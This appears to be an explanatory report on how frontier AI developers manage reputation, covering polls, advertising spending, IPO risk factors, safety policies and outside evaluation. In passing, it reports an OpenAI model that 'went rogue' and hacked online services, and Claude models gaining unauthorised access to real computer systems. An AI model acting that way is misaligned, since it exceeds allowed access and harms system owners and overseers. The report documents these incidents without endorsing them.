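# Public image, press coverage and reputation at frontier AI developers: why companies pay for standing, and how it affects regulation and hiring

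## Whose opinion does a frontier AI developer depend on?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence models of its day. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, founded by Elon Musk, which makes Grok. Training such models takes a great deal of money and electricity, large data centres, and specialists who have other offers. Developers depend for all of these on people who can refuse them. They therefore spend heavily on advertising, communications staff and media ventures to influence what those people believe, while reporters and former employees publish accounts that the companies do not control.

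Reputation is what an audience believes about how a company has behaved and will behave. One company can have several reputations at once, because its audiences want different things from it and hear different things about it. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* describes how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeated his warning that AI could cause a "serious employment crisis" just after his company had unveiled a model so powerful that only a few partners got access. A legislator worried about unemployment might take the warning as candour, while someone looking for a first job might hear a threat from a man who stands to profit. Sam Altman, who runs the rival OpenAI, called it "fear-based marketing".

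### What each audience can give or withhold

Customers bring revenue, and they can stop paying or use the product less, but people who dislike AI don't always do either. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports that 42% of 2,055 British adults polled by Deltapoll in June 2026 said they deliberately limit their use of AI, largely over privacy and security. Yet 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid AI even if they wanted to. In the United States, the share of adults who use AI every day for personal purposes rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about one in four now use chatbots daily. Some users are reluctant and are likely to leave once they have an alternative. Axios describes a 20-year-old student in North Carolina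 who feels she has to learn AI to compete for jobs, even where it conflicts with her ethics.

Investors supply capital and can decline to buy shares or insist on a lower price. Most probably care about public opinion because it affects sales and the law. Axios argues that the pressure will grow once the newer AI companies list their shares and have to show revenue growth every quarter. Paul Argenti, a professor of corporate reputation at Dartmouth College, told Axios that the first company to understand corporate communication "is going to win", and that Google and Microsoft have an advantage over the younger laboratories. This is a forecast by a specialist in corporate communication, and Axios gives no sales figures to support it.

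Legislators can impose duties on developers, such as safety testing, disclosure or liability for harm, and regulators decide how strictly to enforce them. Governments are also customers. Legislators' own opinions of a company matter, as do their guesses about what voters think, so developers have a reason to care about people who will never buy their products.

Communities near data centres have the most direct power to block a developer's plans, because a data centre needs a site, permits and a grid connection. Axios cites a CNBC count of 48 projects, worth more than $150 billion, that were blocked or delayed in 2025. In Missouri, a $6 billion project stopped after voters ousted half the city council over it. By autumn 2026, data centres were a prominent issue in major US midterm races, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders,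 Associated Press, 2026).

Polls on local data centres disagree. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which more than 60% of Americans opposed building AI facilities in their area. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* summarises a Politico poll in which only 28% opposed a new data centre nearby and 37% supported one. Support fell to 23% if the data centre would add $5 a month to the respondent's energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Opinion that moves 14 points over $5 a month is not very settled, so differences in question wording could explain much of the gap between the two polls. The drop also suggests that a developer's standing with its neighbours depends on the terms it offers as well as on its name. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports lower initial support in Britain, where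 20% of respondents would support an AI data centre in their area and 48% would oppose it.

A frontier AI developer depends on staff and recruits for their labour. They can turn down an offer, leave for a competitor, or tell outsiders what they saw. They know far more than the public about how a company behaves, so advertising is unlikely to sway them much. Losing a single skilled researcher can hurt a company more than losing many subscriptions.

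Journalists can quote a company's announcement, ignore it, or find out something the company has not disclosed. Apart from a developer's own staff, the other audiences see little of its conduct directly, so they depend on journalists for much of what they believe about it.

### How companies and news coverage reach these audiences

Communications professionals sort messages by who controls them. Paid media is advertising that a company buys. Argenti's example of good paid media was an early Google commercial in which a father writes messages to his daughter. Owned media is the channels a company controls, such as the page on OpenAI's website that announces a new model. Earned media is coverage by others that a company cannot buy. Despite the name, it includes coverage that no company would want. When the technology news site TechSpot reported how many young people trust Sam Altman, it put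 his score next to a reminder that an OpenAI model had gone rogue and hacked several online services. OpenAI had no control over that pairing. This lack of control gives readers more reason to believe earned media and companies more reason to fear it.

News coverage can also matter without changing anyone's opinion of a company. It can influence which issues the public and politicians treat as important, an effect called agenda-setting. Suppose a local newspaper runs a story about data centres and power bills every week for a summer, and by autumn residents are pressing council candidates about power bills. The coverage has set the agenda even if no resident has changed their mind about whether data centres are a good idea.

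Salience is how much public attention an issue is getting at a given time. A pollster can gauge it by asking people to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list, and counting how many mention AI. In most polls about AI, the interviewer instead raises the subject and asks for an opinion. Someone can tell a pollster in September that AI is moving too fast and not think of it when voting in November. Even the Politico poll, in which 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest worry and 21% chose job loss, compares worries about AI only with each other, not with concerns such as rent or health care.

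### Opinion of the technology

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research surveyed 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026, asking whether AI in the United States is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Sixty-four per cent said too fast, 27% said about right and 8% said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 8 October 2026).

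The main figure looks solid, because Pew found almost the same share saying "too fast" when it asked a similar question in February 2026. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace about right, 2% thought it too slow and 16% were not sure. Unlike AP-NORC, Pew recorded "not sure" as a separate answer, so some of AP-NORC's 27% and 8% may be people with no settled view who had to choose an answer.

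The gap between the parties varies more from poll to poll. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast", a gap of 22 points. In a poll for *The Economist* by YouGov (2026), conducted from 29 May to 1 June, the figures were 71% and 66%, a gap of 5 points. AP-NORC also asked which party would handle AI better: 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but neither party has a clear claim to represent that demand.

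Pew's longest-running question is how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel". In its survey of 3,488 US adults on 22–28 June 2026, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% more excited than concerned, and 37% both equally. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) compares the 52% with 37% in 2021. The 2021 question instead referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do (Pew Research Center, 2026, footnote). The change in wording probably had little effect, because 38% said they were more concerned when Pew used the new wording in December 2022.

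Concern about AI among Americans jumped to 52% by the summer of 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. That makes it hard to credit the press coverage of 2025 and 2026 with turning Americans against AI.

Overall concern stayed flat, but it moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Among adults under 30, it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 56% to 47%. Among young adults, 73% also expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% two years earlier.

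Europeans are also wary, though less uniformly. Lahiri (2026), in *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, cites a survey for the European Commission in which 66% believed AI would destroy more jobs than it creates, but 62% viewed AI at work favourably and 84% wanted it carefully managed. In Britain, 24% consider AI positive for humanity and 39% disagree, according to King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*.

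All of these figures measure attitudes to AI as a technology, so they are weak evidence of what people think of OpenAI or Google. Ortutay and Sanders note that leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, and a respondent who answers "too fast" may be agreeing with those leaders.

### Opinion of the companies and their leaders

Fewer polls cover the developers themselves. In 2026, the one that drew the most notice was by CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab, which surveyed 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 and published the results in August. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Most respondents distrusted every one of the nine business leaders listed.

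| Leader | Company | Share who trust them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35 |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31 |
| Elon Musk | xAI | 30 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29 |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | between 26 and 29 |
| Sundar Pichai | Alphabet (Google) | 26 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24 |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21 |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19 |

Where press reports give both shares for a leader, "trust" and "don't trust" add up to 100%, so either the pollster offered no "don't know" option or the published figures leave it out. Respondents who had never heard of Amodei would plausibly have been counted under "don't trust". That may be why he scored below Musk and Zuckerberg, who are far more famous, even though Anthropic, the company he heads, has built its public identity on safety. With a sample of this size, the margin of error is roughly three points, which makes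 the scores of Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg indistinguishable. The nine leaders also include the heads of Nvidia, a chip maker, and Palantir, a data-analysis company known for its military and immigration work, so the bottom of the table is not about frontier AI developers.

Most respondents wanted someone other than these leaders to set the rules for AI. Forty per cent said the federal government must do so, 36% preferred an independent expert body, and 8% wanted no regulation.

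People can distrust an executive and his company to different degrees. The National Desk's *Americans grow wary of AI in social media, express deepening distrust*, an undated article on research by Axios and the Harris Poll, reports that Americans trusted OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia more than Meta, X and ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok. John Gerzema, who runs the Harris Poll, attributed this to existing distrust of the social media platforms on which Meta, X and ByteDance were building AI. In the CNBC poll, by contrast, Altman led Zuckerberg by only two points. The two surveys covered different age groups and used different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive.

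Neither of them compares AI with other unpopular industries, so it is hard to know how bad 24% or 31% is. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* finds that most Britons hold negative opinions of AI firms, but that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. About three in five Britons dislike the AI giants, according to Hale (2026) in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, published on 2 October. Separate British tables from YouGov (2026) put tobacco at 77% unfavourable and 4% favourable, so AI firms still have a good deal of standing to lose.

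A company's own efforts may win back only part of the public's trust. Brookings' *Policy, not PR, will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* argues that public relations will not decide whether young people trust AI. It lists worries about learning, creativity and relationships, none of which depends on the conduct of one particular developer. A company could persuade young people that it is more honest than its competitors and still find them hostile to its products.

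## What do AI developers spend on their image, and what do they expect in return?

AI developers rarely publish what they spend on their image. Most of the public figures come from firms that track advertisements and estimate what each one cost. MediaRadar, Sensor Tower and iSpot have produced totals for AI companies, but they count different companies, media and months, so their totals can't be meaningfully added together.

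### How much they spend

*The Surprising Advertising Strategy AI Companies Are Investing in to Stand Out* (Swant, 2025) reports the smallest total, MediaRadar's estimate that fewer than a dozen AI companies together spent more than $300 million on advertising between October 2024 and October 2025. OpenAI spent $30 million on ChatGPT and Anthropic spent $14.8 million on Claude. Much of the rest came from older software companies. Salesforce committed nearly $77 million to Agentforce, its AI product for businesses, and Microsoft spent at least $59 million on its assistant, Copilot. Google spent nearly $17 million on Gemini.

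Sensor Tower found that generative AI companies spent more than $430 million on advertising in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, over three times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic each increased their spending more than ninefold. These figures come second-hand from *Why AI Companies Are Rediscovering Brand Advertising* (2026), an article by Surface, which sells marketing software and has an interest in making advertising look important.

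iSpot's estimates cover linear television, meaning scheduled channels and not streaming. Marketing Brew (2026) published them for five companies.

| Company | 2025 ($ million) | 1 January to 20 April 2026 ($ million) | 2026 figure as % of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 190.5 | 81.7 | 43 |
| Meta | 65.7 | 64.2 | 98 |
| OpenAI | 65.5 | 64.9 | 99 |
| Microsoft | 61.1 | 34.4 | 56 |
| Anthropic | 16.5 | 21.1 | 128 |

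By 20 April, 30% of the year had passed, so all five were spending faster than in 2025. But the period includes the Super Bowl, where a 30-second slot cost around $8 million, so scaling these figures up to a full year would probably overstate their annual spending.

The trackers' estimates differ where they overlap. According to iSpot, OpenAI spent $65.5 million on television in 2025, more than twice what MediaRadar found for ChatGPT in all media over a mostly overlapping period. For Google, iSpot's figure is eleven times MediaRadar's. Some of the gap arises because MediaRadar's period leaves out the end of 2025. More of it probably comes from which products each firm counts. MediaRadar's $17 million is for Gemini, while iSpot counts all of Google's AI products, which might include a phone with AI features. The two firms may also price the same airtime differently. The figures are most useful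 for following one company over time in one tracker's data, and measured that way, spending is rising fast.

This spending is still small next to the companies' income. Anthropic's revenue was $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Its television advertising up to 20 April was less than 0.5% of that. If its total advertising spending were five times its television spending, the share would be a little over 2%.

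### What the money buys

Most of the advertising that MediaRadar tracked ran online. Outdoor advertising is a small share but growing. OpenAI spent $2.2 million on it in October 2025, up from $870,000 in September. Companies also stage events. Anthropic opened a café in New York that gave away Claude-branded "thinking" caps, and Google used the Sphere, a giant illuminated venue in Las Vegas, to promote Gemini during a Formula 1 race. Swant notes that technology companies have long used billboards to recruit staff and address their peers, as well as to sell.

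Staff are the other large expense. Anthropic tripled its communications team over several years to about 80 people, according to *Tech giants are shelling out up to $400K for AI evangelists* (Angelo, 2026). It offered up to $400,000 a year for a head of product communications, and some postings at OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity offered as much. The average American communications director earns $107,000. If we guess that each of the 80 costs Anthropic $250,000 a year, the team costs $20 million a year, about what the company spent on television in the first 110 days of 2026.

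Angelo presents this hiring as a defence against public scepticism. The job descriptions are less clear about that, and two of them sound like sales jobs. Google told applicants that storytellers are important in "driving customer acquisition and long-term growth", and Adobe, a maker of design software, wanted its "AI evangelist" to show how AI improves marketing.

Developers also pay for standing in ways that advertising trackers don't count, such as grants to newsrooms, election spending and OpenAI's purchase of TBPN, a technology talk show.

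### The Super Bowl exchange

In early 2026 OpenAI was preparing to sell ads inside ChatGPT. On 4 February, four days before the Super Bowl, Anthropic released the first of several commercials satirizing chatbots with ads. *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026) lists their headlines as "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation". Each commercial ended with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

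The commercials didn't name OpenAI, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said on *Good Morning America* that they were only about Anthropic, though probably few people believed her. Anthropic also published a blog post calling its choice to keep ads out of its chatbot a "principled decision". The company argued that people tell chatbots intimate things, and that using those details to sell ads would be disrespectful to them.

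Sam Altman called the commercials "funny" but "clearly dishonest". He also wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", whereas OpenAI wanted to reach billions of people who can't afford a subscription. OpenAI's own Super Bowl commercial was more earnest, promoting its coding tool, Codex, with the message that anyone can build things with AI. During the game, a Codex employee wrote that he preferred OpenAI's positive outlook to Anthropic's negative one, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reposted the comment.

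Other people posted fabricated headlines on the social network X claiming that OpenAI had changed its commercial at the last minute. One carried the byline of a real reporter at the trade publication *Ad Age*, who had to explain that she had not written it. TBPN put up a parody website called Claude With Ads.

It is hard to say what Anthropic got for its money. Marketing Brew describes consumer reactions to the AI commercials in the game as "sharply negative", without separating Anthropic's from the others. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, but there isn't enough evidence to attribute much of that growth to the commercials. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in the week before the game, and OpenAI, Google and Meta advertised in it too. A jump in Claude's use that week could have come from the new model or from the argument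 online. Isolating the commercials' effect would require comparing similar places or people with and without exposure to them, which is difficult when the whole country can watch the broadcast.

Anthropic's promise not to sell advertising also cost it less revenue than it would have cost OpenAI, because Anthropic has a small consumer audience and a large business clientele. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecasts that 5.4% of US internet users will use Claude weekly in 2026, against 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Gemini. Anthropic has kept the promise so far, and Rijo found no sign of an advertising business in the documents that it filed for its share offering that October.

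### Telling product marketing from public standing

An advertisement that shows what a product does and invites people to try it is ordinary marketing, even when it is sentimental. Examples include OpenAI's Super Bowl commercial for Codex and Google's, in which a mother and son used Gemini to picture their new home. Anthropic's billboards around San Francisco in May 2025 promoted the company's image instead. They read "AI that you can trust" and "The one without all the drama", and neither line mentioned anything Claude can do. Many people took the second as a reference to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023. The people driving past the billboards included engineers Anthropic would like to hire, as well as customers.

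The Super Bowl commercials are partly about a product fact, whether a chatbot carries advertising, but "Betrayal" is also an accusation about character.

What a company measures after a campaign can indicate what it wanted from it. The Surface article recommends tracking site visits and brand-name searches to see whether a campaign produced an immediate response, and using surveys and interviews to see what people associate with the company. A developer that counts only sign-ups is selling a product, but one that pays for polls of people who will never subscribe, or advertises where a legislature is about to vote on AI, probably wants something other than sales. Outsiders seldom see the polling, but they can see where and when a campaign runs.

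The way executives and analysts describe a campaign is a poor guide to its purpose. Nicole Greene, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Marketing Brew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were mounting an "ad blitz to build trust", but the reason she gave was commercial: the companies need users in order to collect data, control the customer's experience and make money from it.

Developers also have more incentive to market their own products than to promote AI in general. A developer that persuades Americans that AI is good for them helps its competitors as much as itself, whereas Anthropic keeps the benefit of persuading them that Claude is better than ChatGPT. Developers therefore have reason to spend less on the reputation of AI as a whole than would be best for the industry, and they may damage that reputation while competing with each other. For example, Anthropic paid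 millions of dollars to tell a national audience that a chatbot might betray them.

Axios complained in April 2026 that AI laboratories don't seem to care that consumers hate them. The companies' spending on their image only partly answers this. Some have tripled their communications staff or spent as much on television in four months as in the previous year, but much of the money promotes products, and a company can work hard for customers while doing little about the worries of everyone else. A better reply is that some unpopular behaviour is deliberate. Dario Amodei's warnings about unemployment are bad advertising for AI, and he presumably knows it. He isn't neglecting the public, whether he gives the warnings out of honesty or, as Altman thinks, as a form of marketing.

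### What developers tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission, on Form S-1. The prospectus must describe the main risks to the business, and investors can sue if it misleads them, so it is a more sober source than an advertisement or an interview.

A prospectus's list of risk factors has its own bias, though. Listing a risk protects the company if the risk comes true, as 杨 points out in *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素*, a Chinese account of CNBC's reporting. Companies therefore list almost everything, including bad macroeconomic conditions. A general mention of reputational harm shows little. A company reveals more when it names who might turn against it and over what.

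Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section of the October filing runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when Meta went public. Anthropic brings up its public identity on the cover, where *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit and says the company must balance this purpose against investors' financial interests.

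In the risk section of its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company is telling investors that the stance it uses to advertise itself as the trustworthy developer could also cost them money.

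*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's more specific warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide, and that customers could delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. A damaged reputation would therefore reduce revenue from organisations that buy under contract. Nolan's headline also lists Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks.

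Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger, and wants to "sound as much as possible like a normal company". Readers who expected an ordinary prospectus came away with the opposite impression from readers who knew Anthropic's earlier statements.

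SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, so its filing covers xAI's chatbot, Grok. SpaceX says Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes produce "more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs", as quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. Spicy mode lets users make sexual images and videos, and Unhinged is a combative personality setting, according to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*. SpaceX warns investors that these modes could lead to nonconsensual imagery, "reputational damage" and "user or advertiser backlash". Unlike Anthropic, SpaceX has advertisers to consider, because xAI had bought the social network X, which sells advertising.

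Anthropic fears that politicians will punish it for being too cautious, while SpaceX fears punishment from users, advertisers and regulators for not being cautious enough.

SpaceX also tells investors, in a risk factor about publicity, that Musk and his companies "frequently receive an immense amount of media attention", which could have "a positive or negative impact" on the business and on relations with customers and regulators. The passage appears in newsomix9xl (2026), a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News in which one participant copied out parts of the prospectus. Risk factors don't usually mention a possible benefit. Musk's fame gives his companies attention that others have to buy, but they can't stop it when the news is bad.

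Neither of these SpaceX warnings is about dislike of AI itself, and Gizmodo found no such warning elsewhere in the filing. But SpaceX was aware of the subject, since its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists a YouGov survey called *Most Americans Use AI but Still Don't Trust It* among its sources of market data.

### Do the returns arrive?

For **customers**, quality seems to matter more than image. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second, although the government blacklisted the company in March. It reached $17.0 billion in the third, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Growth had slowed, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to unpopular models and stronger competition from OpenAI. He is one commentator, and revenue might have grown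 faster without the blacklisting. But if reputation had a large effect on business customers, it should have been visible that year. Even according to the Surface article, which favours brand advertising, such advertising can't create trust when a product or a company's conduct fails.

**Investors** have readily funded an unpopular industry. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion. When it met bankers and investors in San Francisco that summer, they repeatedly asked its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, about competition, pressure on profits from freely available models, and what would happen if data centre construction slowed. Public opinion matters to the last question because neighbours and politicians can slow construction. According to the same CNBC report, people familiar with the plans expected Anthropic to list the public backlash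 as a key risk for that reason.

**Consent to build data centres** may be the most valuable return, and the evidence on it is the worst for the companies. Anthropic alone has committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing capacity. In a Heatmap News survey cited in 凤凰网's *曝Anthropic招股书把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素* (2026), a Chinese news report, 75% of Americans opposed a data centre near their home. A year earlier, 43% were in favour and 42% against. Gallup found 70% opposed in May 2026. These results fit the Annenberg survey better than the more favourable Politico poll, so the level of opposition remains uncertain. The rise in Heatmap's survey is harder to dismiss, and it happened while AI advertising tripled. Advertising may have kept opposition from rising further, but most of it wasn't about data centres, and there is little reason to expect a commercial for a coding tool to change anyone's mind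 about them.

Concessions are a more direct approach. Companies usually offer tax revenue and well-paid construction work. The statistician Nate Silver published an interview about why people hate data centres, and participants in a Hacker News discussion argued over it. One said that local governments competed for the projects because of the tax revenue, and that union leaders welcomed the jobs. Another answered that residents had real grievances, including strain on the grid, subsidies and jobs that are mostly temporary. They agreed that companies had used non-disclosure agreements, which kept officials from discussing the deals. One participant added that this also stopped towns from working out what their consent was worth. These accounts are third-hand, but the mechanism is plausible. A town that doesn't know what its neighbour got can't bargain well, and residents who learn of a secret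 deal are likely to resent it even if the terms are good.

In the Politico poll, support fell sharply at the prospect of even slightly higher energy bills. This suggests that the most valuable concession would be a credible promise to keep bills from rising, which would protect more support than most advertising could win. To be credible, the promise would probably have to take the form of a contract or a regulated tariff. Some politicians are no longer waiting for companies to offer concessions. In August 2026 Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an executive order setting strict standards for data centres. On the same day, Byron Donalds, who had proposed limits on data centres in Florida, won the Republican primary for governor there.

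Anthropic's experience in 2026 is discouraging for developers that expect **favourable law** in return. In February, the month of Anthropic's Super Bowl campaign, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon later designated it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, and that the company took both offline. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had reportedly told the White House that one of the models could reveal information about software vulnerabilities if a question was rephrased.

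Dozens of security executives signed a letter defending Anthropic's model, and in August a federal district court ruled that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. But in September a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation. Anthropic's good reputation among security experts did not protect it from officials who disliked its position. Its refusal lowered its standing with the administration but may have raised it with some of the public, so it is hard to say that a better reputation in general would have helped.

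**Recruits** are the audience on whom a small effect would bring the largest financial return. Anthropic spent $2.2 billion on stock-based compensation in the first half of 2026, for about 5,300 employees. If a good reputation let it offer 1% less stock, it would save $22 million in six months, slightly more than its television advertising cost up to 20 April. This figure is only illustrative, because the value of stock awards depends on the share price and nobody has shown that advertising lowers what researchers ask for. But it explains why a company with few consumer users might put up billboards in San Francisco advertising its lack of drama.

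## Is a reputation for safety evidence of safe conduct?

Anthropic's billboards in San Francisco advertised "AI that you can trust". A careless developer could have rented the same space at the same price, so the slogan is weak evidence of how Anthropic behaves. Actions that are much harder for a careless company than for a careful one are better evidence. Developers publish safety policies, report their own failures, give outside evaluators access and occasionally turn down contracts, and some of these actions are far stronger evidence than others.

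### How a costly signal works

A costly signal is an action that would not be worth taking for a company that lacked the quality it claims. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973, using education as his example. Employers can learn something about applicants' ability from a degree even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get one.

Suppose that half of all AI developers are careful, half are careless, and outsiders can't tell them apart. A solid reputation for care is worth $100 million to a company. Any developer can invite inspectors in. This costs a careful company $20 million, mostly in staff time. It costs a careless one $150 million, because it must also fix the problems inspectors find or lose customers when the inspectors publish them. A careful company therefore gains $80 million by inviting inspectors, while a careless one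 would lose $50 million and so doesn't invite them. Outsiders who see inspectors at work can correctly conclude that the company is careful.

If the inspection is replaced by a written safety policy that costs either company $5 million, both companies publish one. Outsiders therefore learn nothing from the policies and give each company an even chance of being careful. Those even odds are worth $50 million to each company, which leaves it $45 million ahead. Neither can stop, because outsiders would assume that the one company without a policy was careless, so a whole industry can keep paying for an uninformative signal.

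Even the inspection stops working if the prize gets large enough.

| Value of a firm reputation for care | Who invites inspectors | Chance that an inspected company is careful |
|---|---|---|
| Under $20 million | Nobody | – |
| $100 million | Careful companies only | 100% |
| $200 million | Careful companies and a third of careless ones | 75% |
| $300 million or more | Everyone | 50% |

Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $200 million when outsiders are fully convinced by an inspection, and the inspection costs a careless company $150 million. A careless company would then profit from being inspected, so some of them do it. Each one that does makes outsiders less sure that an inspected company is safe. Once outsiders are only 75% sure, the reputation is worth $150 million, and no more careless companies have a reason to be inspected.

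The prize for frontier AI developers has been growing fast. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, so an expense that would once have deterred a company that was only pretending to be safe may no longer do so. The example also assumes that the inspectors are competent and that the company can't send them home early. How much a signal shows in practice therefore depends partly on who can check it and whether the company can withdraw it, as well as what it costs.

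### Safety policies

A developer's safety policy usually describes dangerous abilities that a model might acquire and the precautions the company will then take. Writing the policy costs little. The company faces the larger expense of taking the precautions only when a model reaches one of the policy's thresholds. The company itself normally judges whether that has happened, and it can rewrite the policy beforehand.

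OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025 so that it could relax some requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 commitment to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. It argued that stopping alone while competitors continued would not make anyone safer. Critics read both changes as retreats. The companies' reasoning may well be sound, but it means that their promises had always depended on what competitors did. The promises were therefore weak evidence of how the companies would act when safety put them at a competitive disadvantage.

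Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes further updates to its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Anyone can compare the old wording with the new, but it is much harder for an outsider to know whether a company changed a threshold because the old one was badly written or because a model was about to cross it.

A written threshold is still useful, because other people can hold the company to it, as happened to Anthropic that autumn.

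### Reports on a company's own failures

Anthropic disclosed an embarrassing lapse in the August report. Over 11 months, it had handled 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon classifiers, the filters meant to catch requests for help with such weapons, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). The company also downgraded a verdict it had published in February. Two weeks before the August report, it had disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

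Zvi Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he wrote that Anthropic had revealed alarming things "that it did not have to disclose". He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that the company would choose to publish all of them. He acknowledged that his favourable view assumes Anthropic is "not silently omitting the worst of it".

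A company can't take back a disclosure like this, and competitors and journalists will quote it for years, so it is evidence of candour. But candour is only one part of safe conduct, and running without the filters for 11 months is evidence against careful operation. The disclosure is probably a reason to trust Anthropic's reports a little more and its internal checks a little less.

Silence can also be informative. If readers know that a company has tested its models but has not published the results, they can guess that the results were bad. Readers can only make this inference when they know what the company tested, which is a good reason to prefer regular reports under fixed headings to occasional admissions of problems.

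### Outside evaluation and the August report

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, comes closest to the inspectors in the example. What its involvement proves depends on the terms, which varied widely across three pieces it published on Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR (2026) described the terms of an evaluation of one model, Claude Mythos 5.1. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) described the terms of a review of part of the August report. The largest of the three was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

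| Published | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks and other information from Anthropic, plus a few tests of METR's own | Could review and edit it |
| 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it; redacted nothing |
| 5 November | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

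A company could truthfully advertise "evaluated by METR" after any of these. But November was the only time the evaluators saw enough to catch the company in an error and had a secure right to announce that something was missing.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

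Part of the evidence was a composite score from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and the ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration.

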